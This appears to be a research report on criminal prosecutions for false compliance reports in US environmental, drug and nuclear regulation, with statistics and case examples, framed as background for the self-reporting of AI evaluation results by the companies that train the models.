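# False reports as licensing crimes: prosecutions in environmental, drug and nuclear law, and what they imply for AI evaluation results

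## How self-reported licences work and which lies are crimes

Self-reporting is a form of regulation in which a licence holder measures its own compliance and sends the results to the regulator. Much of US environmental, drug and nuclear law works this way. A factory samples its own wastewater, a drug company runs the trials of its own product, and a power station tests its own safety equipment. Government inspectors visit, but much of what they review is documents the firm produced. Congress has made lying in those documents a crime, separate from the crimes of polluting a river, selling a bad drug or running an unsafe plant.

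Lawyers often say that prosecutors charge people for lying more often than for what they lied about. Whether that is true, and by what measure, now matters for AI too, because the companies that train the most capable models test those models themselves and report the results. Anyone who proposes criminal penalties for falsifying those reports is borrowing, even if unknowingly, from the law on water permits and reactor licences.

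### Why regulators use the firm's own data

Nuclear power is probably the most closely watched of the three industries. Even so, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US power reactors, put the baseline inspection programme at 2,012 hours per reactor site a year, down from 2,165 in 2000. That is about one person's full-time working year, for a site that runs day and night. In March 2026 the Commission voted to reduce the programme. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, that vote, together with changes from 2025 and others still at the proposal stage, cuts baseline hours by 38%. If the cut applies to the 2,012 figure, roughly 1,250 hours remain. The Commission's reason is that plants have performed better since 2000, but the reduction means that more of what the NRC knows about a plant will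 come from the plant itself.

Section 308 of the Clean Water Act, in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* title, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make polluters monitor their own discharges. The owner of a discharge point has to keep records, maintain monitoring equipment, take samples where and when EPA specifies, and report the results. EPA can enter the site, copy the records and take its own samples to spot-check the firm's numbers. The public can also see the discharge data, because the Act does not let a firm withhold it as a trade secret.

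An honest report can expose the firm that files it to civil penalties. The Act's civil penalty clause has no mental-state requirement, so reporting ammonia above the permit limit is close to admitting a violation in writing, and the penalty in the statutory text is up to $25,000 a day. That gives the firm an obvious reason to report a lower number, but doing so risks the criminal penalty for false reports.

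### From water sample to signature

A plant's permit might allow it to discharge a set amount of ammonia into a river. The permit specifies where, how often and by what method the operator must take samples. The operator fills the bottle, labels it and logs the time, and a laboratory analyses the sample. Someone at the plant then copies the result into a discharge monitoring report, the form on which US water-permit holders periodically report their measured pollutant levels, and the plant files it with the state agency or EPA.

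The federal rule *Signatories to permit applications and reports* (eCFR, text of July 2026) requires a responsible corporate officer, rather than laboratory staff, to sign a corporation's report. This can be a vice-president in charge of a principal business function, for example, or a plant manager with real authority over spending and compliance. The officer can delegate signing only in writing, with a copy to the regulator, and only to a person or post with overall responsibility for the facility or for the company's environmental matters.

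The signer makes a certification, a signed statement that the report is true. The signer certifies "under penalty of law" that they directed or supervised the report's preparation, within a system designed to have qualified people gather and evaluate the information. The central promise is that the information is "to the best of my knowledge and belief, true, accurate, and complete," based on the signer's inquiry of the people who manage that system or gathered the data. The signer also acknowledges that a knowing violation can bring a fine and imprisonment.

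So the signer does not guarantee that the ammonia figure is correct. If a laboratory technician invented it and the signer asked sensible questions and believed the answers, the certification is true although the number is false, and the technician is the one who can be prosecuted. A signer who asked nobody anything has certified an inquiry that never took place, so the certification is false even if every number in the report is right. The closing acknowledgement also makes it harder for signers to claim later that they didn't know lying on the form was illegal.

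Now suppose the ammonia was over the limit. The excess discharge is the underlying breach, meaning the violation of the licence or safety rule itself. If the operator reports the true figure, that breach is the only violation. If the operator enters a lower figure, waters down the sample or disables the meter, there is also a reporting offence, which is the crime of making a false statement, falsifying a required record or tampering with a monitoring device. An operator who skips a month of sampling and makes up plausible numbers commits a reporting offence even if the discharge stayed within the limit. Skipping the samples also breaches the permit, though, so lies that don't involve any breach are rarer than the definitions suggest.

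### From patient visit to drug application

In a clinical trial, data pass through more people before reaching the regulator. A doctor serving as an investigator, the person in charge of the trial at one site, takes a patient's blood pressure and writes it in the chart. Site staff copy the reading onto a case report form, the trial's standard record for each patient. The drug company's monitors compare the forms with the charts, and its statisticians combine the data from every site into tables. The company includes these tables in an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which a company official signs. FDA rules require the investigator to keep adequate and accurate case histories, and to retain them for two years after the agency approves the drug, so that an inspector can check the tables against the charts.

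The underlying breach might be giving the drug to a patient whose kidney disease should have excluded her under the protocol, the trial's written plan. The reporting offence would be changing her laboratory result so that she appears eligible, or recording a visit she never made. EPA can send someone to inspect an outfall, but nobody can go back and measure a patient's past blood pressure, and the chart is often the only record. Because the data pass through several people before reaching the FDA, the company official who signs the application may also have been deceived.

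### From technician to nuclear regulator

Many of a reactor's records stay on site. A technician tests a valve, or walks a fire round (a patrol through rooms where the fire protection is out of service), then ticks off the steps and signs the sheet. A supervisor reviews the sheet, the plant files it, and NRC inspectors read a selection of the filed sheets. The plant sends the result to the NRC only when a reporting rule or a licence application requires it.

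The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, section 50.9 of its regulations, requires information to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", whether a licensee gives it to the Commission or only has to keep it on file. A false tick on a required record can therefore break the rule even if the record never leaves the plant. The same section obliges a licensee to tell the NRC within two working days of information it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety. This duty is easy to escape because it applies only once the licensee has identified the information as significant. A plant that never works out what its data mean has nothing to notify under that paragraph.

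The eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct*, section 50.5, applies to individuals, including employees, contractors, suppliers and consultants. One paragraph forbids deliberate misconduct that puts the licensee in violation, or would have if nobody had caught it. Another forbids deliberately submitting information that the person knows to be incomplete or inaccurate in some respect material to the NRC, even if the person submits it only to the licensee or to another contractor. A technician breaks the first rule by skipping the fire round on purpose, and the second by signing the sheet as if the round had taken place.

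This report describes section 50.5 as it stood in June 2026 and section 50.9 as it stood in October 2025. Both may change. A presidential order of May 2025 required the Commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists a cut in routine reporting and record-keeping among the proposals of September 2026. That cut would also narrow the reporting offence, because section 50.9 covers a record in the plant's files only if some rule requires the plant to keep it.

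### The offences and their penalties

A prosecutor with a false report can usually choose between the regime's own statute and Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the general federal criminal code, which applies to every industry. Title 18, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, includes section 1001, the general false-statement offence, as well as the offences of falsifying records, wire fraud and conspiracy. The Clean Air Act and the Atomic Energy Act are both in the Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title. Several of the offences require the false statement to be material, meaning that it could have influenced the official decision at stake. The table gives maximum penalties for a first conviction, with fines as stated in each statute.

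| Offence | Conduct | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1001, false statements | Concealing a material fact, making a materially false statement, or using a document that contains one, in a federal matter | Knowingly and willfully | 5 years (8 in terrorism and certain sex-offence matters); Title 18 fine |
| 18 U.S.C. 1519, falsifying records | Altering, destroying, concealing or falsifying a record | Knowingly, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation or an agency's proper administration of a matter | 20 years; Title 18 fine |
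| 18 U.S.C. 1343, wire fraud | Using interstate electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception | Intent to defraud | 20 years (30 if a bank or similar institution is affected); Title 18 fine |
| 18 U.S.C. 371, conspiracy | Agreeing to commit a federal offence or to defraud the United States or an agency, plus one act towards it | Intent to achieve the agreed aim | 5 years, or the misdemeanour maximum if the aim is only a misdemeanour; Title 18 fine |
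| Clean Water Act 309(c)(4) | False material statement in a document that the Act requires someone to file or keep; tampering with a required monitoring device or method | Knowingly | 2 years; $10,000 |
| Clean Air Act 113(c)(2) | As for water, plus omitting material information, failing to file or report, and failing to install a monitor | Knowingly | 2 years; Title 18 fine |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act 301(e) and 303(a) | Failing to keep a required record or make a required report; refusing access to records | None for the basic offence; intent to defraud or mislead for the felony | 1 year and $1,000; 3 years and $10,000 for the felony |
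| Atomic Energy Act 223(a), with 10 CFR 50.5 and 50.9 | Breaking NRC rules, including those on accurate information and deliberate misconduct | Willfully | 2 years and $5,000 (20 years and $20,000 with intent to injure the United States or aid a foreign nation) |

A false figure on a discharge monitoring report can expose its author to up to two years in prison under the Clean Water Act or up to five under section 1001. To convict under section 1001, the prosecutor must also prove that the author acted "willfully". According to the Justice Department's *False Statements*, the maximum fine for an individual under section 1001 is at least $250,000, compared with the $10,000 stated in the Clean Water Act. If the prosecutor can show that the author meant to obstruct or influence the agency's handling of a matter, section 1519 raises the maximum prison term to twenty years. Congress added that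 section in 2002, and it applies even if no investigation has begun.

The environmental statutes punish false statements less severely than knowing violations. Under the Clean Water Act, a knowing illegal discharge carries up to three years in prison and a fine of $5,000 to $50,000 for each day, while a first false statement carries up to two years and a single fine. Under the Clean Air Act, most knowing violations carry up to five years and false statements up to two. If prosecutors do prefer to charge false statements, the maximum sentences in these two Acts are not the reason, though Title 18 could be.

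The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act also define the reporting offence differently. EPA summarises the water offences as making a false statement in a document and, separately, tampering with monitoring. Its summary of the air offences includes omitting material information and failing to file. The Clean Water Act's false-statement clause mentions neither, but a polluter who knowingly files nothing still violates section 308. A prosecutor can charge that violation under the clause that covers illegal discharges, which has a three-year maximum sentence, so the statutory maximum is higher for not filing than for filing a false report.

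Drug and nuclear law rely more on general provisions. The record-keeping offence in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers failing to keep required records or make required reports, and prosecutors generally use Title 18 for a false drug application. Section 223 of the Atomic Energy Act does not mention false statements either. It makes it a crime to willfully violate the Commission's safety rules, including its accuracy rules, so the skipped fire round and the false signature carry the same maximum sentence of two years.

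The wire fraud section of the U.S. Code requires a scheme to defraud or to get money or property, so it fits a laboratory that bills for tests it never ran better than a town that hides a sewage spill. The revisers' notes to section 371 in the U.S. Code cite an early Supreme Court ruling that conspiracy to defraud the United States includes any conspiracy to impair, obstruct or defeat the lawful functions of a government department. Two employees who agree to send EPA false numbers fit that description even if nobody profits.

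### Counting the lie against the breach

Whether prosecutors charge the lie more often than the breach depends on the measure. Suppose a plant exceeds its ammonia limit for a year, and a manager and a technician together produce twelve false monthly reports. The indictment might contain one count of knowing discharge, twelve of false statement and one of conspiracy. Charges for the lie then outnumber charges for the breach by at least twelve to one. Counting defendants instead gives a tie, because both people are accused of deception and both of pollution. A third measure is the lead charge, the one that prosecutors record as the main charge against a defendant, and the result then depends on which charge they entered. A reader of the whole file might well decide that the case was about the ammonia, since the reports were falsified to hide it.

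Published counts of pollution prosecutions differ in much the same way. Sorting cases by statute section does not resolve the differences, because the Clean Water Act's three-year clause covers failures to sample and report as well as illegal discharges, so this method will count some reporting violations as pollution. Counts of prosecutions also do not show how many breaches and lies occurred. Lies could make up most of the charges in an industry and still be less likely than breaches to end in court, if enough lies went undetected.

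## What counts of environmental prosecutions show

Most counts of federal pollution prosecutions are evidence against the claim that prosecutors charge defendants with lying more often than with polluting. The usual charge in a water case is illegal discharge, and only about one case in six includes a false-statement charge. The claim is closer to the truth when researchers count any deception by defendants, whatever the charge, and when defendants held a permit.

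### Clean Water Act cases by main theme

EPA publishes a short summary of each prosecution that results from its criminal investigations. Ozymy and Jarrell (2021) reviewed 2,588 of these summaries, covering 1983 to 2019, in *Illegal Discharge* and found 828 prosecutions under the Clean Water Act, with 1,495 defendants. Two coders recorded the charges, defendants and penalties in each case, and agreed on about 95% of the items.

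Ozymy and Jarrell then sorted the cases by main theme. They put 680 (82%) under illegal discharge, 99 (12%) under false reporting, 39 under illegal dredging and filling of wetlands or waterways, and 8 under tampering with a monitoring device. Two summaries were too vague to classify. If illegal dredging and filling count as underlying breaches, and tampering as a reporting offence, breaches outnumber reporting offences by 719 to 107, or nearly seven to one.

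This method puts each case in one category even when it would fit two. In Elkins, West Virginia, for example, city workers pumped landfill leachate into a stream and altered the logs to hide it. The case counts only as an illegal discharge. Ozymy and Jarrell concede that in many cases they found it hard to tell which crime was central.

The charges provide a rough check on the classification by main theme. At least one defendant faced a false-statement charge in only 135 cases, or 16%. The two reporting categories contain 107 cases, so in at least 28 of the 135, lying was not the main theme.

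The false-reporting cases were also more often against individuals. The principal defendant was a person rather than a company in 70 of the 99, while the discharge cases split almost evenly, 342 to 338. A likely reason is that a false report has a signature or initials on it, and a discharge usually doesn't.

In a later, smaller count, *All Dried Up* (Ozymy and Jarrell Ozymy 2022), the same two researchers classified 75 water-pollution prosecutions that ended between January 2017 and January 2021. They judged that 60% were mainly about unpermitted discharges, a category that includes companies exceeding their permits. Ocean pollution and fraudulent testing or monitoring each made up 15%, and the rest were mostly drinking-water and wetlands cases.

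False-statement charges appeared in 19 of the 75 cases, or 25%, compared with 16% in the longer series. This is weak evidence of a shift towards charging false statements. At the older rate there would have been 12 such cases, only seven fewer. The later group also includes prosecutions under the drinking-water and ship-pollution statutes, and some of those prosecutions were about false samples or records.

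### Charges and conduct across all pollution law

*Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime* (Uhlmann 2014) covers fewer years in more detail. David Uhlmann, a law professor and former head of the Justice Department's Environmental Crimes Section, worked with 120 law students to collect the indictments, plea agreements and judgments for 864 defendants in 664 cases. The defendants were charged between 2005 and 2010 after EPA investigations. At least three students examined each defendant's file, and supervisors then reviewed every case twice. The study covers all the pollution statutes but leaves out cases that were only about wildlife.

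Prosecutors charged 375 of the 864 defendants (43%) under Title 18, more than under any other statute. The Clean Water Act came next with 307, then the Clean Air Act with 164, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (the hazardous-waste statute) with 117, and the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships with 89. Half the defendants faced more than one count, so many of them appear under two or more statutes.

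Title 18 ranks first partly because it is a single code, whereas Congress spread the pollution offences over several Acts. The ranking therefore does not prove that prosecutors prefer to charge defendants with lying. The other 489 defendants, a majority, faced no Title 18 charge.

Not every Title 18 charge involves lying, either. The most common was conspiracy, brought against 191 defendants. For 55 of them, the aims of the conspiracy did not include false statements, concealment or obstruction, so they may only have agreed to discharge waste illegally. Prosecutors brought Title 18 false-statement charges against 170 defendants, or 20% of the total, and obstruction charges against 72.

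Prosecutors charged 131 of the 307 water defendants with discharging without a permit and 93 with breaching one. They charged 56 under the pretreatment rules, which govern what a business may send to a public sewage works, and 21 over oil spills. Allowing for overlap, 289 of the 307 had committed some kind of discharge violation. Only 22 faced false-statement charges under the Act itself, and 14 faced tampering charges.

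Those last two figures understate how often defendants are charged with lying, because prosecutors can bring those charges under Title 18 instead. Including Title 18 charges, Uhlmann counted 51 water defendants (17%) who made false statements or obstructed justice. Ozymy and Jarrell's 16% is a share of cases rather than defendants, but it comes from different records over a much longer period, so the agreement between the two percentages is fairly good evidence that the true figure is around one in six.

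The students also recorded what each defendant had done, whether or not prosecutors charged it. They looked for three kinds of deception:

- deception in committing the offence, such as running a hidden pipe around the treatment equipment (36% of defendants)
- false reports or records (39%)
- a cover-up afterwards, such as lying to investigators or destroying evidence (24%)

Of the defendants, 545 (63%) had done at least one of these things, and 236 had done more than one. Only 17% had caused significant harm to the environment or public health.

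The gap between 63% and 17% comes partly from Uhlmann's definitions. He defined deception broadly enough to include a hidden bypass pipe, which is a way of polluting in secret rather than a reporting offence. His definition of harm was narrow. It covered injuries or deaths, dead animals, an evacuation or emergency response, a clean-up costing more than $100,000, or similar damage, plus any case where prosecutors charged endangerment. If he had included every case with potential contamination, the harm figure would have been 73%. The 39% for false reports and records matches the reporting offence most closely, and is probably the most useful number in the study for anyone interested in self-reporting.

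The students usually gave every defendant in a case the same coding, so one manager's lie could count against a co-defendant who never lied. Counting cases instead of defendants lowers the figure from 63% to 59%, which suggests that this rule did not distort the result much.

Prosecutors rarely charged anyone solely for paperwork failures that didn't involve a lie. Of the 864 defendants, one was charged only with failing to keep records, three only with failing to monitor, and 18 only with failing to report pollution. Another 184 were charged only with permit offences, meaning that they had no permit or had violated the one they held.

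Uhlmann later extended the data to cover 2005 to 2014, tracking four aggravating factors: significant harm, deception, repeated violations and operating outside the regulatory system. At least one factor was present for 98% of defendants, compared with 96% in the original six years. The share of defendants operating outside the regulatory system rose by nearly 40%.

Uhlmann (2017), in *Panel I*, presented a preliminary breakdown of charges before the final quality checks. Among Title 18 defendants, the share charged with conspiracy rose from 51% in 2005–2010 to 60% in 2011–2014. The share charged with obstruction rose from 17% to 23%, and with fraud from 12% to 20%. Yet the share of all defendants who had deceived someone did not rise to match. Uhlmann suggested that prosecutors may have been relying more on Title 18 to emphasize the familiar criminal features of these cases. If so, the number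 of charges can rise without any increase in lying.

### Lead charges

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, uses freedom-of-information requests to obtain federal prosecutors' case records, which list a lead charge for each defendant. TRAC's *Environment Prosecutions for July 2025* covers 39 defendants whose cases reached the district courts that month. The lead charge was dealing in illegally taken fish or wildlife for 22 of them and conspiracy for five. The list of top lead charges includes no false-statement charges, but it also includes no charges under the Clean Water Act.

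TRAC's "environment" category consists largely of cases about animals. EPA referred only 13% of the prosecutions that month, and the departments of Homeland Security, the Interior and Commerce referred most of the rest. The difference in scope also explains why TRAC's totals are so much higher than Uhlmann's. TRAC's *Environment Prosecutions Decline Under Obama* reports 927 defendants in the 2007 fiscal year, when the average in Uhlmann's study was 144 a year. Someone who took the TRAC list as a count of pollution cases would wrongly conclude that prosecutors almost never charge people with lying or water pollution.

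Even a list restricted to pollution would mix discharge and reporting offences, because section 1319 of title 33 covers both under the Clean Water Act. TRAC's *Convictions for 2010* counts 32 convictions in the 2009 fiscal year with that section as the lead charge. Any of them could have been for a discharge, a false report or a disabled meter. A lead charge of conspiracy also leaves the underlying offence unclear.

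More recent data give the number of cases but not their subjects. TRAC's *Environment Prosecutions for March 2026* counts 16 new defendants in nine cases and puts prosecutions 43.6% below their level a year earlier, without listing lead charges. The Justice Department's *Environmental Crimes Bulletin* (2026) describes individual cases but mixes subjects. Its June issue lists reptile trafficking and the Key Bridge crash in Baltimore alongside vehicle emissions testing. Its April issue includes a case against a sewage-works operator over both discharging too much coliform bacteria and reporting that the tests had shown compliance. A count by lead charge would record that case under only one of the two.

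### How the answer changes with the measure

The table collects these counts. The lead-charge row comes from TRAC, the two rows on 828 cases from Ozymy and Jarrell, and the rest from Uhlmann.

| Measure | Group counted | Underlying breach | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead charge | 39 environment defendants in district courts, July 2025, wildlife included | 29 wildlife or other animal charges | No false-statement charge listed; 5 conspiracy charges, aim not recorded |
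| Main theme | 828 Clean Water Act cases, 1983–2019 | 719 (87%) | 107 (13%) |
| Any charge under the Clean Water Act | 307 water defendants, 2005–2010 | 289 (94%) | Up to 36 (12%) |
| Any charge, Title 18 included | The same 307 defendants | 289 (94%) | 51 (17%) |
| Any false-statement charge | 828 Clean Water Act cases, 1983–2019 | No matching figure | 135 (16%) |
| Title 18 false-statement charge | 864 pollution defendants, 2005–2010 | No matching figure | 170 (20%) |
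| False reports or records, charged or not | The same 864 defendants | No matching figure | 336 (39%) |
| Deception of any kind, charged or not | 307 water defendants, 2005–2010 | No matching figure | 153 (50%) |
| Deception of any kind, charged or not | 864 pollution defendants, 2005–2010 | No matching figure | 545 (63%) |

Breaches are more common than deception wherever the table allows a direct comparison. The 63% figure is consistent with this, because most of the defendants who deceived someone were also polluting, and a defendant can appear in both columns. The figure does show that deception is much more common in these cases than charges for it. About half of the defendants in water cases had deceived someone, but only about a sixth faced charges for false statements or obstruction.

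### Defendants who never had a permit

Someone who dumps waste into a river without a permit has no discharge monitoring report to falsify. That person can still lie to an investigator, but mostly can't commit the reporting offences that matter most in a self-reporting system. Including such defendants therefore makes underlying breaches a larger share of the totals.

Among all 307 water defendants, those with some discharge violation outnumber those charged under the Act with false statements or tampering by about eight to one. Counting only the 93 defendants charged with breaching a permit lowers the ratio to under three to one. The lower ratio is a rough estimate, because some of the pretreatment defendants also held permits, and adding them would raise it.

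These figures from Uhlmann show the same pattern when the cases are grouped by statute. "Outside the system" means that the defendant made no real attempt to comply with the regulatory scheme and usually never got a permit.

| Statute charged | Defendants | Outside the system | Deception of any kind | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Conservation and Recovery Act | 117 | 67% | 39% | 29% |
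| Clean Air Act | 164 | 36% | 70% | 18% |
| Clean Water Act | 307 | 32% | 50% | 12% |
| Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships | 89 | 15% | 91% | 4.5% |

Hazardous-waste defendants were the most likely to be outside the system and the least likely to have deceived anyone. Most had stored or disposed of waste without a permit, and only four of the 117 faced a false-statement charge under the hazardous-waste statute. Ship defendants were the opposite. The United States usually has no jurisdiction over what a foreign ship dumps on the high seas, so prosecutors charge the false record that the crew presents in port. Air defendants were slightly more likely than water defendants to be outside the system and also more likely to have deceived someone, so these two groups don't fit the pattern neatly. About two-thirds of the air defendants were in asbestos cases, which have little to do with routine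 emissions reports.

Kathleen Brickey, a law professor, found a similar division in an earlier study of 140 hazardous-waste prosecutions from 1983 to 1992, which used case summaries written by EPA investigators. According to Uhlmann, she concluded that prosecutors gave priority to rogue operators who made no pretence of complying and to "permit holders who lie to conceal their noncompliance". A permit holder's breach often becomes a criminal case because of the lie, whereas a rogue operator is prosecuted for the breach alone.

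Similarly, Uhlmann writes that most criminal cases over water permit violations involve excess discharges that the permit holder did not disclose on the required discharge monitoring reports. He gives no count, so the claim rests on his reading of the files and his years as a prosecutor. If he is right, most prosecuted permit holders had filed false or incomplete reports, even when the charge was for the discharge.

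This may also explain why the claim is so popular among lawyers. A lawyer who advises refineries and sewage works deals almost entirely with permit holders, and rarely with people who dump waste without a permit. For that lawyer's clients, a false report probably is the most common route to a criminal case. Permit holders are also the relevant group for understanding how criminal law treats licensed companies, but none of these studies reports results for them alone.

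### What the counts miss

Plea bargaining changes which offenses appear in the charges. Uhlmann looked specifically for negligence charges that were part of a plea deal, and found that 62 of the 129 defendants charged with negligent violations of the Clean Water Act had acted intentionally. False reports can go uncharged in the same way. The manager of a Louisiana sewage works told employees to submit fraudulent water samples, and according to Ozymy and Jarrell the resulting charge was a negligent violation. Prosecutors could also drop the charge for the discharge and keep the one for the false statement. Nobody has measured which happens more often, so the net effect on the figures is unknown.

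All the studies also depend on the government's account of events. An indictment sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove, and they have good reason to describe any deceit in detail, because it makes a technical violation look like a crime. That could inflate the 63% figure. Uhlmann had also proposed the aggravating factors he was testing, including deception, although the layers of student review limit how much this could have affected the coding.

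EPA's case summaries probably err in the other direction, because some are only a few lines long and a lie they leave out can't be coded. Ozymy and Jarrell Ozymy warn that they often had to pick the primary crime from limited information. For example, they classed one biodiesel company's case as an illegal discharge, although the company had also tampered with its monitoring devices. The database also has gaps. The BP prosecution over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which ended in a $4 billion penalty, did not come up when Ozymy and Jarrell searched it for their longer study.

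More seriously, neither Uhlmann nor Brickey compared the prosecuted cases with cases that prosecutors declined or that the government handled through civil penalties. Criminal cases are a small part of enforcement. In 2010, federal prosecutors charged 157 of the defendants in Uhlmann's study, while the Justice Department filed 172 civil suits for EPA and the agency issued 1,802 final administrative penalty orders. Without knowing how many violators in those civil and administrative cases lied, we can't say how much lying raises the risk of prosecution.

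How much lying raises the chance of prosecution depends on how common lying is among all violators. Suppose that 63% of prosecuted defendants are liars. If 60% of all violators lie, a liar is only about 14% more likely to be prosecuted than an honest violator, but if 5% lie, a liar is about 32 times as likely to be prosecuted. The published figures are compatible with either rate of lying.

The closest thing to a comparison group is a 2003 study by Jeremy Firestone, which Uhlmann also summarises. Firestone took a random sample of 325 criminal, civil and administrative cases from 1990 to 1997 and tested whether politics, environmental damage and previous violations affected which route EPA chose. A similar study that recorded whether each violator had lied would answer the question much better than another count of indictments.

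Finally, these are almost entirely federal cases. Most plants send their discharge monitoring reports to a state agency, and state officials investigate and prosecute most state-level environmental crime. Federal counts could therefore miss much routine falsification and much routine dumping. The effect of missing cases is easier to judge for ships. EPA has wanted for years to leave ordinary ship cases to the Coast Guard, and Uhlmann's data would not include a case that EPA did not investigate. Nine in ten of the ship defendants he counted had deceived someone, so his totals probably understate the share of federal pollution cases that are about a false record.

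## Environmental cases: discharge reports, ship records and emissions tests

An operator can falsify pollution data at any stage from the discharge pipe to the signed report, and the stage often affects what prosecutors can charge. Prosecutors sometimes charge both the discharge and the falsification, and sometimes only the falsification. Against foreign ships and car makers, they have had few other charges available.

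### Discharge monitoring reports

According to the Justice Department, a project manager named Fulton at the sewage works in El Reno, Oklahoma, sent a laboratory fraudulent samples that were sure to show E. coli well below the permit limit. The laboratory's measurements were genuine, but Fulton reported them as if they described the plant's treated wastewater. A judge gave Fulton two years' probation and a $10,000 fine.

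North Water District Laboratory Services tested wastewater for businesses and public agencies around Houston, Texas. Between February 2021 and February 2024, its chief executive, Derek McCoy, and its director of client services, Deena Higginbotham, altered results that exceeded permit limits for ammonia, E. coli and phosphorus. John Montgomery, a compliance coordinator whose employer provided services to water boards and treatment plants, also took part. The three used electronic "back doors" to change the data without creating the standard audit trail, which logs who edited what. On June 11, 2026, all three pleaded guilty to the Clean Water Act's false-statement offence, and the court set sentencing for September 3.

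The Justice Department's account of the case mentions no charge for the discharges, although the altered figures hid real discharges. A laboratory has no outfall or discharge permit, so to charge its staff with the pollution, prosecutors would probably have to show that they had helped a treatment plant pollute.

The Justice Department's *Chief Executive Officer Sentenced to 36 Months in Prison* describes how DiAne Gordon, a chief executive from Memphis, fabricated discharge monitoring reports and submitted them to state regulators. She invented at least 405 laboratory reports and custody forms, which record who handled a sample on its way to the laboratory, and was sentenced for the fabrication. An investigator may still be able to recover the original of an altered result, but if nobody tested the water, there is no reading to show whether the discharge was legal.

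Prosecutors may charge only the false reporting even when they know about the violation it concealed. Herbert Corn, the superintendent of an Indiana treatment plant, filed false reports between 2004 and 2007 that hid violations of the Clean Water Act. He pleaded guilty to five counts, all for false statements, according to the Justice Department. The court sentenced him to a year in prison on each count, to be served at the same time.

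Christopher Jones ran the sewage works in Fort Gaines, Georgia, under contract and filed its reports. In April 2026, the Justice Department charged him over both the pollution and the reports. Prosecutors allege that he discharged too much coliform bacteria into the Chattahoochee River on July 8 and 9, 2025, and submitted reports over the following weeks that showed compliance. They charged the false reports under section 1001 of Title 18 instead of the Clean Water Act's own, milder false-statement offence, so he could face more prison time for the reports than for the discharge.

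A case in Nashville also combined the two. Managers at a waste treatment company, Onsite Environmental, had employees send untreated wastewater into the city sewers, and they tampered with a sampling device the city had installed to monitor the company. One manager pleaded guilty in April 2026 to conspiring to defraud EPA. The other faced charges of conspiracy, bypassing treatment and tampering. The court had already fined the company $512,000. The Justice Department says this was $16,000 for each day of bypassing, which works out to 32 days.

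Prosecutors do not always charge a false statement as a separate crime. Kayla Hartley ran operations at an Oregon plant that accepted about 500,000 gallons of industrial wastewater, containing hydrofluoric acid and heavy metals, without a permit for it. When regulators told her to apply for one, she claimed that the plant would process only "clean slurry" and "oily slurry". The Justice Department calls that claim knowingly false, but she pleaded guilty to conspiracy and illegal discharge, with no separate false-statement count.

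Among these reporting cases, people who ran testing businesses received the longest sentences. Gordon received 36 months. Tennie White, who owned a Mississippi laboratory, received 40 months after a jury convicted her of two false-statement counts and one of obstruction. According to the Justice Department, a manufacturer had hired her to test its wastewater and complete its monthly reports from the results. John Couey, another Mississippi laboratory director, received 18 months for falsifying more than 1,000 reports. His laboratory served over 100 towns, agencies and businesses, according to the Justice Department, so his false reports made the records of many permit holders unreliable, whether or not they knew.

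### Water companies in England and automatic monitors in China

Two English water companies also falsified data, and the authorities treated them differently. Severn Trent gave the economic regulator, Ofwat, false figures for leakage from its pipes. The Serious Fraud Office prosecuted the company, which pleaded guilty to two offences and was fined £2 million in 2008. Ofwat set performance targets for leakage, but leaking was not a criminal offence, so the company's only crime was reporting false figures.

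Southern Water manipulated the sampling of its sewage works for years. It sometimes arranged an "artificial no flow", for example by taking wastewater away in tankers so that nothing was coming out when a sample was due. Ofwat dealt with the misreporting as a civil matter in 2019, in a £126 million settlement, almost all of it rebates to customers. The Environment Agency prosecuted the pollution separately. In 2021 the company pleaded guilty to 51 offences covering nearly 7,000 illegal discharges, and a court fined it £90 million for them. A court had also convicted five employees of obstructing the Agency's investigation.

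China's rules make tampering with pollution monitoring part of the pollution offence. The crime of polluting the environment, in Article 338 of the Criminal Law, requires serious pollution, which prosecutors often prove by the quantity or concentration of what a factory released. Under an interpretation by the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, in force since 2017 and reissued in 2023, they can instead prove that a major permit holder falsified its automatic monitoring data or interfered with the monitor, and also discharged a listed pollutant such as ammonia nitrogen or sulphur dioxide. They don't have to prove how far the discharge exceeded the limit, which the tampering may have made impossible to establish.

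A different offence, damaging a computer information system, covers people who falsify readings without polluting anything. In 2016, officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the intakes of government air monitors to make the air seem cleaner, and a court jailed them for this offence.

### Ships and the oil record book

Water mixed with oil and fuel collects in the bottom of a ship's engine room. Under MARPOL, the international treaty on pollution from ships, the crew must pass this bilge water through a separator and may release it only if the oil content is no more than 15 parts per million. They must keep the rest on board until they can unload it in port. The engineers must log these operations in an oil record book.

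Separators clog, and unloading waste in port costs money. *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the crew of the containership *MSC Samira III* used portable pumps and hoses to bypass the pollution equipment between June 2024 and January 2025. On the tanker *Swift Winchester*, crew members moved oily waste into the sewage tank and discharged it from there, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. V. Ships Norway, A.S*. An accurate entry in the record book would reveal the crime, so the engineer usually leaves the discharge out or records a treatment that never took place.

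The United States usually can't prosecute a foreign ship for a discharge outside US waters. The treaty leaves prosecution to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, and American officials can only send it their evidence. The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, the US law that implements the treaty, applies to foreign ships mainly while they are in US waters.

The ship then enters an American port, where Coast Guard rules require it to maintain an oil record book and inspectors ask to see it. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Jho* that a ship must have an accurate book when it enters US waters, even if the crew made the false entries at sea. The discharge remains outside American jurisdiction, but US prosecutors can charge having a false book in port as a separate offence.

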